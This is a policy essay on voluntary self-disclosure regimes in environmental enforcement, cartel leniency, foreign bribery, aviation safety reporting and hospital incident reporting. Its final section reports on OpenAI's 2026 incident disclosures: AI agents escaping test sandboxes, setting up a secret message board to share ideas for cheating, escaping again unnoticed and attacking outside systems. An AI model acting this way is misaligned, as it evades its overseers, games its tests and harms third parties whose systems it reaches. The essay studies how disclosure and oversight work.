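Toffel and Short also asked whether the disclosers deserved the lighter treatment. In the 2007 version of their work, facilities had fewer recorded violations after they disclosed. But inspectors who trust a facility may look less closely or cite it less often, which would produce the same result. The 2008 version examined toxic releases caused by abnormal events such as spills and tank ruptures, reasoning that regular audits should catch poor maintenance before it causes an accident. These releases fell at disclosing facilities with clean records, and there was no evidence of a fall at the others. This measure relies on companies' own reports rather than on inspectors. Firms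 that were already becoming more careful may also have been more likely to disclose.

*Does Self-Policing Help the Environment?* (Stafford 2005) compared overall hazardous waste compliance before and after the policy began and found no significant effect. This need not conflict with Toffel and Short, because the policy could help the few facilities that use it without noticeably changing the average. In 2001, inspectors targeted the facilities most likely to be in violation and found violations at about a third of the hazardous waste facilities they visited. Even if the overall rate were only a tenth of that, there would have been about 21,000 violators, compared with 325 facilities that disclosed. Firms may also have audited themselves and fixed violations without disclosing them, which would help the environment but not show up in disclosure counts.

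Because few facilities disclose violations, the EPA could save little time by excusing disclosers from inspection, even though Kaplow and Shavell's model shows that such savings are possible in principle. In 2005, the EPA regulated roughly 1.1 million facilities, of which about 1,500 disclosed a violation and 21,000 were inspected or evaluated.

### Automatic processing and a softer enforcement policy

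The number of companies disclosing each year rose until 2002, fell sharply in 2003, peaked in 2005 and then fell for two years, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists. In August 2008 the EPA announced two initiatives to reverse the decline and encourage companies to report violations that were doing real harm. The agency now offers special terms to companies that have just bought a facility and want to correct violations they inherited. These companies have less to fear from disclosure because someone else committed the original violations.

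Since December 2015, firms have had to submit almost all other civil disclosures through an online system that processes them automatically. According to the EPA, for most violations of the right-to-know law that meet every condition, firms immediately receive a notice that the matter is closed without a penalty, provided the report is accurate and complete. The agency spot-checks these cases. For other violations, including all those under the clean air and clean water laws, firms receive only a letter acknowledging the report. If the EPA later considers taking action, it decides then whether the firm qualifies for leniency.

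The system saves staff time, but it gives firms certainty only about paperwork, not emissions. That is likely to reinforce the pattern Pfaff and Sanchirico found, although they studied only the 1990s. Stafford wanted to repeat their comparison for later disclosures, but the EPA's database did not contain enough information.

Automatic processing also makes verification more important, because a false or incomplete report can close a case before any official reads it. The EPA says it screens the more serious group of reports for criminal conduct and imminent hazards. According to the National Law Review, the EPA's inspector general found that the agency lacked adequate controls to ensure this screening worked, and recommended national guidance, training and performance measures.

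The threat of enforcement behind the Audit Policy may now be weakening. On December 5, 2025, the head of the EPA's enforcement office, Craig Pritzlaff, told staff in a memo to put compliance ahead of long negotiations or aggressive action in all civil enforcement (Fish and Walkley, 2026, *Client Notice EPA Memorandum*). The memo took effect immediately and covers existing cases as well as new ones. Geis and Patel (2026), in *Aligning With EPA's 'Compliance First' Enforcement Policy*, expect the agency to rely less on formal enforcement. ArentFox Schiff, a law firm that recommends using the Audit Policy, raises the question in *How EPA's Audit Policy Can Benefit Compliance Focused Businesses* of why a business should audit itself when the authorities say they prefer assistance to enforcement.

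The memo could provide a good test of what happens to voluntary disclosure when enforcement declines, but it only states priorities, and showing whether disclosures have fallen would require counts of inspections and disclosures for 2025 and 2026. If fear of enforcement matters, disclosures should fall most among facilities that inspectors used to visit often, probably after a delay, since firms may take time to believe that the risk has changed. Total disclosures would be a poor measure, since new owners may report more simply because companies are buying more factories, and reports of missing forms could hold steady because they are so easy to make. A better measure would be disclosures of emissions by existing owners, compared between states that kept up their own inspections and states that relied on the EPA.

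## Cartel leniency and foreign bribery: who else could report

A firm that fixes prices with its competitors risks being reported by any of them, whereas a factory that hides an emission mainly has to worry about inspectors. Competition authorities have designed their disclosure regimes to exploit this risk. Under the American cartel leniency programme, the first member to report pays no fine and its cooperating employees escape prosecution. A firm that reports a few hours later can only plead guilty and hope for a smaller fine. The European Union also reserves full immunity for the first firm, but it cuts later firms' fines by up to half.

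### Two firms and a race

Suppose two firms have fixed prices and their cartel has just broken up, so neither has future profits from it to protect. The fine is 100. The first firm to report pays no fine but spends 5 on lawyers and on helping the investigation. If both rush to report, each has an even chance of arriving first. Without a report, the authority has a 10 percent chance of finding the cartel. The firms' expected costs are:

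| | B stays silent | B reports |
|---|---|---|
| A stays silent | A: 10, B: 10 | A: 100, B: 5 |
| A reports | A: 5, B: 100 | A: 52.5, B: 52.5 |

Firm A does better by reporting, whether or not firm B reports, and the same is true for B. Both therefore report, and each expects to pay about five times as much as if both had stayed silent.

If the chance of outside detection falls to 2 percent, joint silence costs each firm an expected 2, which is less than the 5 it would spend on reporting, so two firms that trust each other keep quiet. Such firms would report only if the chance of detection were at least 5 percent, the same threshold that the condition r ≤ pF gives for a single violator. But a firm that doubts its partner may report even below that threshold. Even if the authority had no chance of finding the cartel, A would do better to report if it thought B was more than about 10 percent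 likely to report.

The race also removes much of the conflict between leniency and deterrence. A lone polluter offered these terms could violate the rule, confess and pay 5. When two cartel members race to report, each expects to pay 52.5, and with five members each expects to pay 81. The authority can therefore forgive the first reporter completely and still make price fixing more costly than before.

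A profitable cartel is harder to break up, because a firm that reports it also loses the profits. *When Can We Expect a Corporate Leniency Program to Result in Fewer Cartels?* (Harrington and Chang, 2015) cites a researcher's count of 110 European Commission cases from 1996 to 2012 in which a firm received leniency. In only 13 of them, a firm applied while the cartel was still operating.

Laboratory experiments suggest that distrust among cartel members can deter cartels even without inspectors. *Trust, Leniency and Deterrence* (Bigoni, Fridolfsson and colleagues, 2014) found that when the first firm to report received immunity, a high fine strongly deterred cartels even if the authority had no chance of detecting them by itself. Without leniency, the probability of detection mattered more. *Corporate Leniency Programs for Antitrust*, a review by Hinloopen, Onderstal and Soetevent (2023),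 describes another experiment in which leniency worked better with a high fine and a low chance of detection than with a low fine and a high chance of detection.

Participants in such experiments are usually undergraduates, whereas real price fixers may have known one another for years. Leniency was less effective in experiments that let participants talk freely, which may have helped them build trust. The experimenters always collected the fine once someone reported, so the results suggest that partners can replace an authority's detection but not its sanctions.

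### The American programme before and after 1993

The US Justice Department's Antitrust Division has offered immunity from prosecution since 1978. Under the original programme, officials had wide discretion over whether to grant it to a firm that reported before an investigation began, according to the department's *Detecting and Deterring Cartel Activity Through Effective Leniency Program*. The Division received about one application a year, and none led it to an international cartel.

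In 1993 the Division made immunity automatic for a qualifying first reporter if no investigation had begun, and possible even after one had started. It also protected all officers, directors and employees who cooperated. Applications rose to more than one a month, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Status Report Corporate Leniency Program*. By 2004 they were coming in at nearly 20 times the old rate, according to *Cornerstones Of An Effective Leniency Program* (Hammond, 2004), a speech by the Division's director of criminal enforcement.

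Before 1993, the United States could investigate, fine and imprison price fixers, but that enforcement capacity alone produced few reports. A firm's lawyers could not tell it whether confessing would protect it from prosecution. Comparing the periods before and after 1993 does not isolate the effect of automatic immunity, because the Division made the three changes together and Congress had raised the maximum corporate fine from $1 million to $10 million in 1990. Companies paid more than $2.5 billion in antitrust fines between 1997 and 2004, over 90 percent of it from investigations that leniency applicants had assisted, so the programme contributed to the heavier sanctions that gave firms a reason to use it.

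Hammond listed severe sanctions, fear of detection and predictable treatment as prerequisites for leniency. He had an interest in praising the Division's work, but he gave useful examples. The Division had been investigating the vitamin industry for more than two years, and had already uncovered conspiracies in several smaller vitamin markets, before the French company Rhône-Poulenc asked for immunity and helped the Division break the main cartel. More than half of the Division's 50 or so international investigations had begun with leads from an investigation of another market, so a confession in one industry can raise the chance of detection in another.

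Fear of prison also gave employees a reason to report before their companies did. An executive or secretary who has taken part in price fixing can apply for immunity separately, and if one of them applies first, the company may lose its chance. Few individuals applied, but Hammond thought the possibility pushed companies to report sooner. He also described cartels that fixed prices in Europe and Asia but not in the United States, sometimes their largest market, because the executives did not want to risk prison there.

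### Counting cartels nobody has found

More leniency applications do not necessarily mean fewer cartels. Miller (2009), in *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement*, used 20 years of Justice Department charges to try to infer what happened to undetected cartels. Discoveries rose after the new leniency programme began and then fell back.

For example, suppose 20 cartels form every year and the authority eventually finds half of them, or 10 a year. Leniency then raises the share it finds to three-quarters. Discoveries jump at first because the authority is also catching older cartels, and they should then settle at 15 a year if firms keep forming cartels at the old rate. If discoveries instead return to 10, only about 13 cartels a year can be forming. The early rise is therefore a sign that detection improved, and the later fall is a sign that leniency deterred some firms from forming cartels.

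Miller's statistical tests are consistent with both effects. But discoveries would also fall back if surviving cartels learned to hide better, or if the authority's success rate rose only briefly. The study covers one country and one reform, with no unaffected group for comparison. Its results make deterrence plausible but don't rule out the other two explanations.

European evidence is less encouraging. Hinloopen and colleagues describe a study by Brenner of 61 cartels that the European Commission fined between 1990 and 2003. After the EU introduced leniency in 1996, investigations became about a year and a half shorter and fines rose, but the Commission did not detect more cartels. A later study found that self-reports increased after the EU clarified in 2002 who would qualify for full immunity. As in the United States, firms seem to have responded once they could predict what would happen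 if they reported.

### How leniency could leave more cartels standing

Harrington and Chang point out that most earlier models of leniency treated the authority's other enforcement as fixed. In their model, the authority must discover an unreported cartel, choose to investigate it and win the case. It accepts every leniency case because those are easy to win, but each one leaves less staff time for other cases. Since applications come mainly from dying cartels, prosecuting those cartels adds convictions without stopping much price fixing.

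A hypothetical authority has enough staff for ten ordinary investigations a year, each of which shuts down an active cartel. It introduces leniency and receives eight applications from cartels that have already collapsed. If each application takes half the work of an ordinary case, the authority has capacity left for six ordinary investigations. Convictions rise from 10 to 14, while the number of active cartels it shuts down falls from 10 to 6. The policy reduces the number of cartels only if the prospect of a race to report deters enough firms from colluding to make up for the four active cartels the authority no longer shuts down.

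Low fines make that unlikely. Harrington and Chang prove that if fines are low enough, leniency increases the number of cartels whenever the work a leniency case takes, as a fraction of the work an ordinary case takes, exceeds the fraction of cartels the authority would otherwise investigate. For an authority that discovers a fifth of cartels and investigates half of those, the cutoff is a tenth of the work of an ordinary case. This result holds even if the authority chooses its remaining cases as well as possible.

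Their evidence that this happens in practice is anecdotal. In 2007, one critic said the European Commission's cartel directorate had about 60 staff for 50 cases. A former chief economist at the Commission thought leniency cases took as long as others. Chile capped fines at around $25 million per firm while pursuing a suspected cartel in a chicken market with annual sales of about $1 billion. None of this establishes that cartels became more common in either place, but it makes the number of applications a poor measure of success. In simulations, leniency sometimes shortened the lives of unstable cartels while letting the most stable ones last longer.

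The model has a more hopeful result for authorities that discover very few cartels by themselves. They have few investigations to crowd out, so full immunity never does harm and usually reduces the number of cartels. This requires complete immunity, because if the first reporter had to pay even a small part of the fine, nobody would apply once detection became unlikely enough. The result also assumes that the authority wins every leniency case, which may not hold where courts lack money or independence.

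*The Effectiveness of Leniency Programs when Firms choose the Degree of Collusion* (Emons, 2020) models firms that can also obtain leniency after an investigation has started. If the firms are patient enough, leniency does not reduce collusion and may increase it, and raising a low probability of investigation does not necessarily improve deterrence.

### Why applications fell

The number of leniency applications in OECD countries, most of which are rich democracies, fell by 58 percent between 2015 and 2021, according to the OECD's *The Future of Effective Leniency Programmes* (2023). It then rose for two years, reaching 383 in 2023, the highest total since 2016, before falling again in 2024 (OECD 2025). The table shows levels, with 2015 set at 100, calculated from the yearly changes the OECD reported for a wider group of countries. The figures for applications and dawn raids (surprise searches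 of company offices) exclude the United States.

| | 2015 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leniency applications | 100 | 67 | 36 | 41 | 79 | 63 |
| Dawn raids | 100 | 117 | 42 | 89 | 72 | 71 |
| Cartel investigations | 100 | 92 | 73 | 66 | 70 | 84 |

Weaker enforcement may have contributed to the fall in leniency applications, but it does not explain the timing very well. The explanation is that authorities came to rely on leniency and stopped looking for cartels themselves, so firms had less to fear. Authorities did open fewer investigations on their own initiative as applications fell (Competition Policy International, 2022), and raids and applications both collapsed in 2020, when the pandemic kept inspectors at home. But applications had already fallen by a third by 2019, while raids became more common, and in 2023 applications rose by 58 percent as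 raids fell. The causation also runs both ways, because an application often gives the authority its grounds for a raid.

Lawsuits by customers are another possible cause of the fall in leniency applications. Immunity from fines does not usually protect a firm from having to compensate the people it overcharged, and a 2014 EU directive made such claims easier. If the first firm to report must pay 30 in damages, and a firm that is caught must pay the same damages plus a fine of 100, reporting has a lower expected cost than joint silence only when the chance of detection is above 23 percent. Applications fell faster in several jurisdictions that had recently introduced private claims. However, they fell just as sharply in the United States, where customers had been suing cartels for decades, so lawsuits cannot be the whole explanation.

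An experiment described by Hinloopen and colleagues also supports doing more to protect the firm that reports. Damages claims discouraged participants from forming cartels but made the remaining cartels more stable. This added stability disappeared when the participant who reported did not have to pay damages.

The OECD also suggests that earlier cases deterred new cartels, that applications naturally decline after a programme's first years, that the risk of prison made conspirators more careful, and that complex international cases made cooperation more expensive. Marvão and Spagnolo, in work summarised by Hinloopen and colleagues, warn that rewarding too many members of the same cartel reduces the advantage of being first. All of these explanations predict fewer applications, but few besides deterrence would be good news. Telling them apart would require an estimate of how many cartels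 remain hidden.

Leniency remained important in 2025. All three British cartel cases that year began with a leniency application, as did two of the European Commission's three, according to JD Supra's *Strengthening Investigative Powers Signifies A Continued Appetite For Enforcement*. One firm in a car battery cartel reportedly avoided a $1.13 billion fine. The Commission's director for cartels described the volume of applications as "healthy", and authorities in Canada and Singapore reported increases. But a high share of leniency cases could also mean that authorities were finding few cartels by other means.

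### Foreign bribery, where the partner rarely reports

A company that bribes a foreign official has a partner in the crime, but that partner usually cannot win immunity by reporting it. Since December 2023 it has also been a crime under American law for the official to demand or accept such a bribe, but an official who confessed to American prosecutors would still risk prison at home. Competitors that lost the contract may suspect a bribe but seldom have proof. The company is therefore in much the same position as the owner of a secret bank account, although employees, middlemen and auditors may still expose it.

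Since March 10, 2026, the Justice Department has applied a single self-disclosure policy to corporate crime other than cartels, which keep their own programme. The policy extends terms the department's Criminal Division already used, as Hogan Lovells' *Closing the gap* (2026) explains, and replaces the separate policies of local federal prosecutors. A company that reports voluntarily, cooperates fully and corrects the problem can avoid prosecution if there are no serious aggravating circumstances, but must give up its profits from the crime.

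The policy also covers near misses, where a company cooperates and corrects the problem but either reported too late to count as voluntary or faces aggravating factors that justify a criminal resolution. Such a company normally gets a non-prosecution agreement of less than three years, no outside monitor, and a penalty reduction of 50 to 75 percent, according to A&O Shearman's *US DOJ releases new uniform corporate enforcement policy* (2026). Prosecutors decide the outcome case by case for companies that qualify for neither set of terms, according to Foley & Lardner's *DOJ Announces First-Ever Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy* (2026).

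A hypothetical company made 50 from a contract it won with a bribe and would also be fined 100 if caught. Reporting with full leniency would cost it the 50, while staying silent has an expected cost of 150 (the 50 plus the fine) times the chance of detection, so reporting is cheaper if that chance is above one third. On near-miss terms, reporting would cost between 75 and 100, which raises the threshold to between one half and two thirds. Cartel leniency can produce reports at a much lower risk of detection, because each firm fears that another will report first.

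The closest thing to a race to report is between a company and its own employees. The DOJ's new corporate enforcement policy refines the rules on how quickly a company must report once a whistleblower is involved. Arnall Golden Gregory's *DOJ Issues First Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy* (2026) advises clients that this makes rapid internal investigations more important. But an employee's tip threatens the company only if prosecutors act on it.

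That became less certain in February 2025, when President Trump ordered a 180-day pause on new investigations under the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act, the American law against bribing foreign officials, unless the attorney general made an exception. In June the Justice Department issued guidelines that let enforcement resume and gave priority to bribery that involved criminal organisations or harmed American companies or national security. Companies still had reason to be cautious, because prosecutors generally have at least five years to bring charges and other countries can prosecute the same bribes.

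The pause's effect on disclosures is not yet clear. The Justice Department announces many of the cases it declines to prosecute, but it does not regularly publish how many companies report bribery, and its announcements can come long after the reports. In August 2025, for example, it declined to prosecute the insurer Liberty Mutual over bribes in India, which the company had disclosed in March 2024, almost a year before the pause. The Criminal Division also made its leniency terms more generous in May 2025, while the pause was still in force, so even a reliable count of that year's disclosures would not separate the effect of the reduced threat of prosecution from the effect of the new terms.

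## Aviation and hospitals: reporting in order to learn from errors

American pilots send the government tens of thousands of reports a year about errors and hazards, including many that no inspector would have found. The rules largely protect pilots from punishment for what they report. Safety reporting therefore looks like the strongest evidence that a disclosure regime can work without a strong enforcer.

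A near miss between two aircraft usually leaves no evidence for an investigator to find. Both land normally, and perhaps only the crews and a controller know that anything happened. The same mistake may kill people next time, so an aviation authority wants to hear about it. Punishing the crew might make them more careful, but it would also give other crews a reason not to report. But an authority that never punishes anyone may leave dangerous people at work.

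### Why pilots report to NASA

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, first tried to collect such reports itself. In a 1968 circular, *Near Midair Collision Study*, it offered pilots and controllers immunity if they reported near collisions in the air. It withdrew the offer at the end of 1971. According to *FAA History Lesson* (2007), a Get the Flick blog post that reproduces the FAA's own chronology, officials saw no further need for immunity because later reports had confirmed what they learned in the first year.

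According to Eisenbraun (1980), in *The Aviation Safety Reporting System*, pilots' groups believed the FAA had manipulated the study's data or left some out. After an airliner crash in Virginia killed 92 people in December 1974, the FAA started a broader reporting scheme, again with immunity. Most aviation organisations opposed it, and few reports came in. In April 1976 NASA took over receiving the reports. NASA does research on aviation safety but has no power to fine pilots or suspend their licences. Its scheme, the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), is still running.

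The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets out the current rules. Anyone who uses the airspace or works in aviation can file a report, and the form includes a strip for the reporter's name and contact details. NASA first checks each report for crimes and accidents. It sends reports of crimes to the Justice Department and the FAA, and reports of accidents to the FAA and the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes. NASA leaves the names on these reports. For every other report, it stamps the strip with the time, returns it to the reporter and keeps no copy. It also deletes anything else that could identify the people involved, and does so before passing any urgent warning to the FAA.

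The FAA may not use an ASRS report to punish anyone, except in cases of crime or accident. It can still act on what it learns elsewhere, for example from a controller who saw the same event. It may then find that the pilot broke a rule, but it will not impose a fine or suspension if the case meets certain conditions. The pilot must prove, with the returned strip, that he or she reported the event to NASA within ten days of the violation, or of the date when he or she knew or should have known about it. The violation must have been inadvertent and must not have involved a crime, an accident or a lack of competence. The FAA must also not have found the pilot in violation of any rule in the previous five years.

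The scheme loses little information by excluding accidents, because investigators examine crashes anyway. Excluding deliberate violations matters more, since those may never come to light.

### What the waiver is worth

A pilot who files with ASRS gives the FAA no identifying information and pays nothing, whereas someone who joins a tax amnesty has to disclose a violation to the authority and pay the tax. Filing is therefore a kind of free insurance against a penalty. A pilot who cares only about the penalty files when k < pF, where k is the effort of filling in the form, p is the probability of detection and F is the sanction.

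Suppose a suspension would cost a pilot $10,000 in lost pay, and there is a 2 percent chance that the FAA will hear about the mistake from someone else. If filing an ASRS report leads the FAA to waive the suspension, the report is worth $200 on average and takes perhaps half an hour. By contrast, a Swiss tax evader who cared only about money needed a better than even chance of being caught before reporting made sense. Weak enforcement is therefore enough to make ASRS attractive, but the waiver would have no value if the FAA never punished anyone.

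Pilots often file reports to get the waiver, according to *NASA ASRS Reports*, a guide from the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association. The waiver probably also affects which events they report. A pilot who strays from an assigned altitude while a controller is watching has more to gain from filing than one whose mistake nobody saw.

But the waiver cannot explain every report. Eisenbraun describes how early ASRS alerts led one airport to resurface a dangerously slick runway and officials to correct faulty charts. A pilot who reports a slick runway usually has no violation to excuse. Such pilots may report because they want the hazard fixed, and are more likely to report again if they see it fixed.

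### Immunity or trust?

The move from the FAA's reporting scheme to NASA's in 1975 and 1976 helps to separate the effect of immunity from that of trust in the people who receive the reports. According to Get the Flick's *FAA History Lesson* (2008), the FAA's scheme already offered pilots and controllers immunity for timely reports, except in cases of accidents, crimes and reckless or wilful conduct. NASA's scheme kept much the same terms. The main differences were that NASA received the reports and removed the names, and that the leading pilots' and controllers' organisations had agreed to recommend the scheme to their members. Reports eventually rose from about 3,000 to 32,000 a year, according to *The US Aviation Safety Reporting System*.

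This is fairly good evidence that immunity was not enough while pilots distrusted the agency offering it. The FAA had concluded from the near-collision study that people's willingness to report depended heavily on whether it could keep them anonymous. But the FAA-run scheme lasted only about a year, and the organisations' support may have mattered as much as NASA's independence.

A test of the opposite kind nearly took place in 1979, when the head of the FAA, Langhorne Bond, proposed to end what he called "blanket immunity". The FAA thought the waiver was preventing it from enforcing the rules properly. Pilots' groups and a congressional subcommittee objected, and Bond settled for a smaller change. The present waiver protects only the person who files a report, while the original protected everyone involved in an incident if one of them reported it.

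Reporting later grew despite the narrower waiver, but this does not show that immunity was unimportant. Under the old rule, one report could protect a whole crew. Each member now needs a separate report, so narrowing the waiver may itself have increased the number of reports. NASA also receives copies of reports that employees file under other schemes, which makes the total an even poorer measure of pilots' willingness to report their own errors.

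A better test would be whether pilots keep reporting when a recent violation makes them ineligible for the waiver. If they do, the waiver isn't their main reason for reporting. But NASA keeps no names, to protect pilots' identities, so researchers can't use its files to check this against the FAA's enforcement records.

An FAA order proposed in August 2025 and since finalised may provide evidence on whether fear of publicity also discourages disclosure. According to AVweb's *FAA Shields Voluntary Safety Reports*, the order generally exempts information from public records requests if it is shared with a partnership of government and industry safety groups. The FAA argued that members might otherwise hold back sensitive information. If so, they should now share more, especially information that would embarrass them.

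### Airlines that promise to fix the problem

The FAA has kept a role in other reporting schemes, including one in which airline employees report their own violations to both their employer and the agency. A committee reviews each report and can recommend corrective action, according to AIN's *FAA industry safety program needs work, DOT says* (2009). Employees who qualify get retraining or another remedy instead of discipline. Unlike ASRS, this scheme lets the airline and the regulator address the specific person and problem involved.

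That also makes the conflict between learning and punishment harder to avoid. An audit by the transport department's inspector general found that a similar scheme for air traffic controllers limited the FAA's ability to discipline or remove unsafe workers who reported their part in serious events, according to Safety+Health's *OIG: FAA needs to improve incident reporting system oversight*.

A separate scheme lets airlines disclose their own violations without a civil penalty. An airline must notify the FAA as soon as it detects the violation, and normally before the agency learns of it from another source. The violation must be inadvertent, and the airline must stop it at once, fix the cause and audit itself to confirm that the fix worked. The employees' scheme gives airlines a further reason to disclose, because a mechanic's report may reach the FAA anyway. But the pressure to disclose is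 weaker than it is for cartel members, since the FAA can still accept an airline's disclosure after learning of the violation from an employee.

Almost all large American airlines take part, and ten of them made 1,335 disclosures between October 2007 and July 2012. It is less clear how many of the underlying problems they fixed. In 2008, auditors found that the FAA had repeatedly let Southwest Airlines disclose violations of mandatory safety directives without making sure the airline had prevented them from recurring.

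The DOT Office of Inspector General's *Further Actions Are Needed To Improve FAA's Oversight of the Voluntary Disclosure Reporting Program* (2014) assessed whether the agency had improved. The auditors visited ten airlines and the FAA offices that oversee them, and examined 110 disclosures. In 77 of these, inspectors had recorded no details of a follow-up inspection. Inspectors said they kept their notes in other databases, so the repairs may still have been checked. But the confidentiality rules that encourage airlines to report also barred inspectors from identifying voluntary disclosures in those databases. The auditors therefore could not match the notes to the cases, which made it harder to verify what the airlines did after reporting.

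Other findings point more clearly to weak verification. Inspectors at seven of the ten FAA offices did not routinely read the airlines' self-audits, and three of the ten airlines had not done the required audits at all. One airline disclosed that it had missed mandatory inspections of an aircraft battery and promised to upgrade its tracking software. It never completed the upgrade and missed another inspection. The FAA's inspectors did not know that the upgrade was unfinished. At another airline, a new inspector accepted three disclosures of flights with too few flight attendants before discovering that the FAA had already accepted nine similar ones.

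The results were no better for hazardous cargo violations, which airlines disclose under a separate scheme. The DOT Office of Inspector General's *Program and Data Limitations Impede the Effectiveness of FAA's Hazardous Materials Voluntary Disclosure Reporting Program* (2015) reviewed 48 closed cases. In 31 of them, the FAA lacked sufficient evidence that the airline had made all its promised fixes and audited itself. Three of the 31 involved lithium batteries, which can catch fire, on passenger aircraft. The FAA could reopen a case and seek a penalty if an airline broke its promise, but the regional managers the auditors interviewed knew of no reopened cases.

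An airline in this position has good reason to disclose and less reason to pay for an expensive fix. Weak verification can therefore leave the number of reports high while reducing their effect on safety. The audits do not show how often airlines exploited this, and some airlines did more than the rules required. At one, a board of senior managers kept reviewing the response to a missed lightning inspection until another lightning strike tested the new procedure.

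Some of the problems have lasted. Behm (2026), a reviewer for the same inspector general's office, told Congress that maintenance inspectors overseeing the airline SkyWest had not always followed FAA guidance on handling violations, and that turnover among their managers had led to a loss of institutional knowledge. The 2014 audit had found inspectors relying on memory to spot repeated violations, even in offices where managers changed often.

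### Hospitals, where someone checked the records

Nobody knows how many aviation near misses go unreported, because there is no independent list to compare with the reports. In hospitals, patients' medical records come closer to such a list, and they often show harm that nobody reported. The health department's inspector general has twice used them to measure how much harm staff fail to report.

*Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (HHS Office of Inspector General, 2012) started with 780 patients discharged from hospitals in October 2008, all covered by Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for older people. Nurses and medical coders picked out records with signs of possible harm, and doctors examined those records and identified 302 harmful events. The inspector general described each event to the hospital and asked whether its incident reporting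 systems had captured it. The 2025 study used a similar method but also counted events that hospitals had found through other kinds of surveillance.

| | Discharged October 2008 | Discharged October 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients in the sample | 780 | 770 |
| Harmful events in their records | 302 | 299 |
| Events for which hospitals replied | 293 | 266 |
| Captured by the hospital | 14% | 35% |
| Not captured | 86% | 49% |
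| Unclear | – | 16% |

Hospitals probably improved, but the broader definition in the second study accounts for an unknown part of the difference. Both studies may also miss harm that was not entered in the medical record.

All 189 hospitals in the first study had a reporting system, but staff reported only 2 of the 18 events that led to death or permanent disability. For 62 percent of all events, hospital administrators thought that staff had not seen anything to report. Some of these events looked like expected side effects, for example, and others caused harm without any obvious error. Another 25 percent were of a kind that staff usually reported but had not reported this time, perhaps because they were busy or assumed that a colleague would do it. Fear of punishment was not among the main explanations the administrators gave.

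The study may understate the role of fear, because these explanations came from administrators two years after the events, and nurses who kept quiet out of fear were unlikely to have told their managers why. But fear does not easily explain why staff reported every patient fall in the sample and only 1 of 17 events involving catheters. A fall is sudden and easy to recognise, and hospitals train staff to report it. A catheter infection develops over days and may seem like an ordinary complication. HHS Office of Inspector General's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* likewise found that many hospitals in the later study used narrow definitions of harm. Raising the penalty for silence would do little to increase reporting of events that staff do not recognise as reportable.

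Weak enforcement seems to matter more when hospitals must report to outside authorities. HHS Office of Inspector General's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* (2025) examined 94 patient harm events from 2018 that hospitals had recorded. State rules or those of the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, required hospitals to report 15 of these events, and hospitals reported five. Two of the other ten had contributed to a patient's death. Hospitals also voluntarily reported seven of the 79 events they did not have to report.

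Hospitals can lose part of their Medicare payments if they do not report certain infections. But the inspector general found the missing reports only by reviewing records and questioning hospitals, which regulators do not do for every patient. Confusion also contributed. One hospital did not report an infection because its staff believed the patient had arrived with it, while the reviewers found that it had begun more than three days after admission. With only 15 events, the study cannot show how much of the underreporting came from confusion and how much from weak enforcement.

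The inspector general recommended that CMS have hospital inspectors prioritize a rule requiring hospitals to track and respond to harm. CMS neither agreed nor disagreed. The inspector general closed the recommendation in November 2025, although CMS had not carried it out.

### Finding hazards and counting them

One good safety report can reveal a hazard that nobody knew about, even if a hundred others go unwritten. An error in a chart affects every pilot who uses it, so the first person to notice can help everyone else. Finding hazards through safety reports requires less enforcement than a tax amnesty does, because one report may be enough to alert an airport to a slick runway, while a tax office needs most evaders to come forward.

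Counting failures from voluntary reports is difficult. Suppose a hospital harms 100 patients and staff report 14 percent of the cases, producing 14 reports. The next year it harms only 80, but better training doubles the reporting rate to 28 percent. Reports rise to about 22, so the hospital looks more dangerous although it has become safer. Using report counts to compare types of harm is just as misleading. A hospital that set its priorities this way would spend too much on preventing falls and too little on preventing harm from catheters, and administrators in the 2012 study had a very similar worry. Correcting this requires a check that does not depend on the reporters, such as a review of a random sample of records. Proposals to copy ASRS for AI failures would have the same problem.

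Learning also requires someone to act on the reports. In January 2025 an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington. In *FAA Response to the NTSB Final Report on the DCA Accident*, his 2026 testimony to a Senate subcommittee, the head of the FAA, Bedford, accepted that there had been warning signals before the collision. "The issue was not a lack of data", he said, but a failure to act on it. In hospitals, too, few reported events led to improvements. The hospitals in the 2012 study investigated 28 of the 40 reported events and changed their policies after five.

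Safety reporting is least useful against deliberate wrongdoing. A pilot who knowingly breaks a rule cannot get the waiver, and NASA passes on reports of crimes with the pilot's name attached. An airline that deliberately skips inspections to save money does not qualify for leniency either. Colleagues may report such conduct, but otherwise an inspector has to find it. In February 2026, Shepardson reported for Reuters that the transport department's inspector general had found FAA oversight of United Airlines' maintenance insufficient. The agency was so short of inspectors that it had conducted some inspections virtually instead of postponing them.

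## OpenAI's incident disclosures in 2026

When an AI model breaks out of a test, the company running the test may be the only one able to notice, just as two crews may be the only people who know about a near miss in the air. According to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, nobody in Sacramento or Washington could say in July 2026 how often this had happened at companies that did not disclose it. Over the next few months, OpenAI published accounts of a series of such failures. It had no safe harbour, and California has since sued it.

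Most of the incidents involved AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with little supervision. Developers often test agents in a sandbox, a computer environment with no direct route to the open internet.

### Who found each incident

| Incident | When it happened | Who found it first | When OpenAI knew | When others learned of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uploads to public file-hosting sites | October 2025 and January 2026 | Apparently OpenAI | Unclear | September 16 |
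| First escape from a hacking test | Before the July attack | OpenAI staff | Before the July attack | August 5 |
| Attack on Hugging Face | July | Hugging Face | Days after the attack | July 16 from Hugging Face, July 21 from OpenAI |
| Takeover of a German wiki | Spring | Unclear | Weeks before the press reports | Early September |
| Access to Australian government data | June | Unclear | Unclear | September |

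OpenAI had a warning before the attack on Hugging Face. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that agents in a hacking test set up a secret message board in May and June, used it to share ideas for cheating, and eventually reached the internet. Staff spotted the escape and cleaned up the affected system, but the agents got out again two days later and nobody noticed. OpenAI disclosed this publicly on August 5 at a security conference in Las Vegas.

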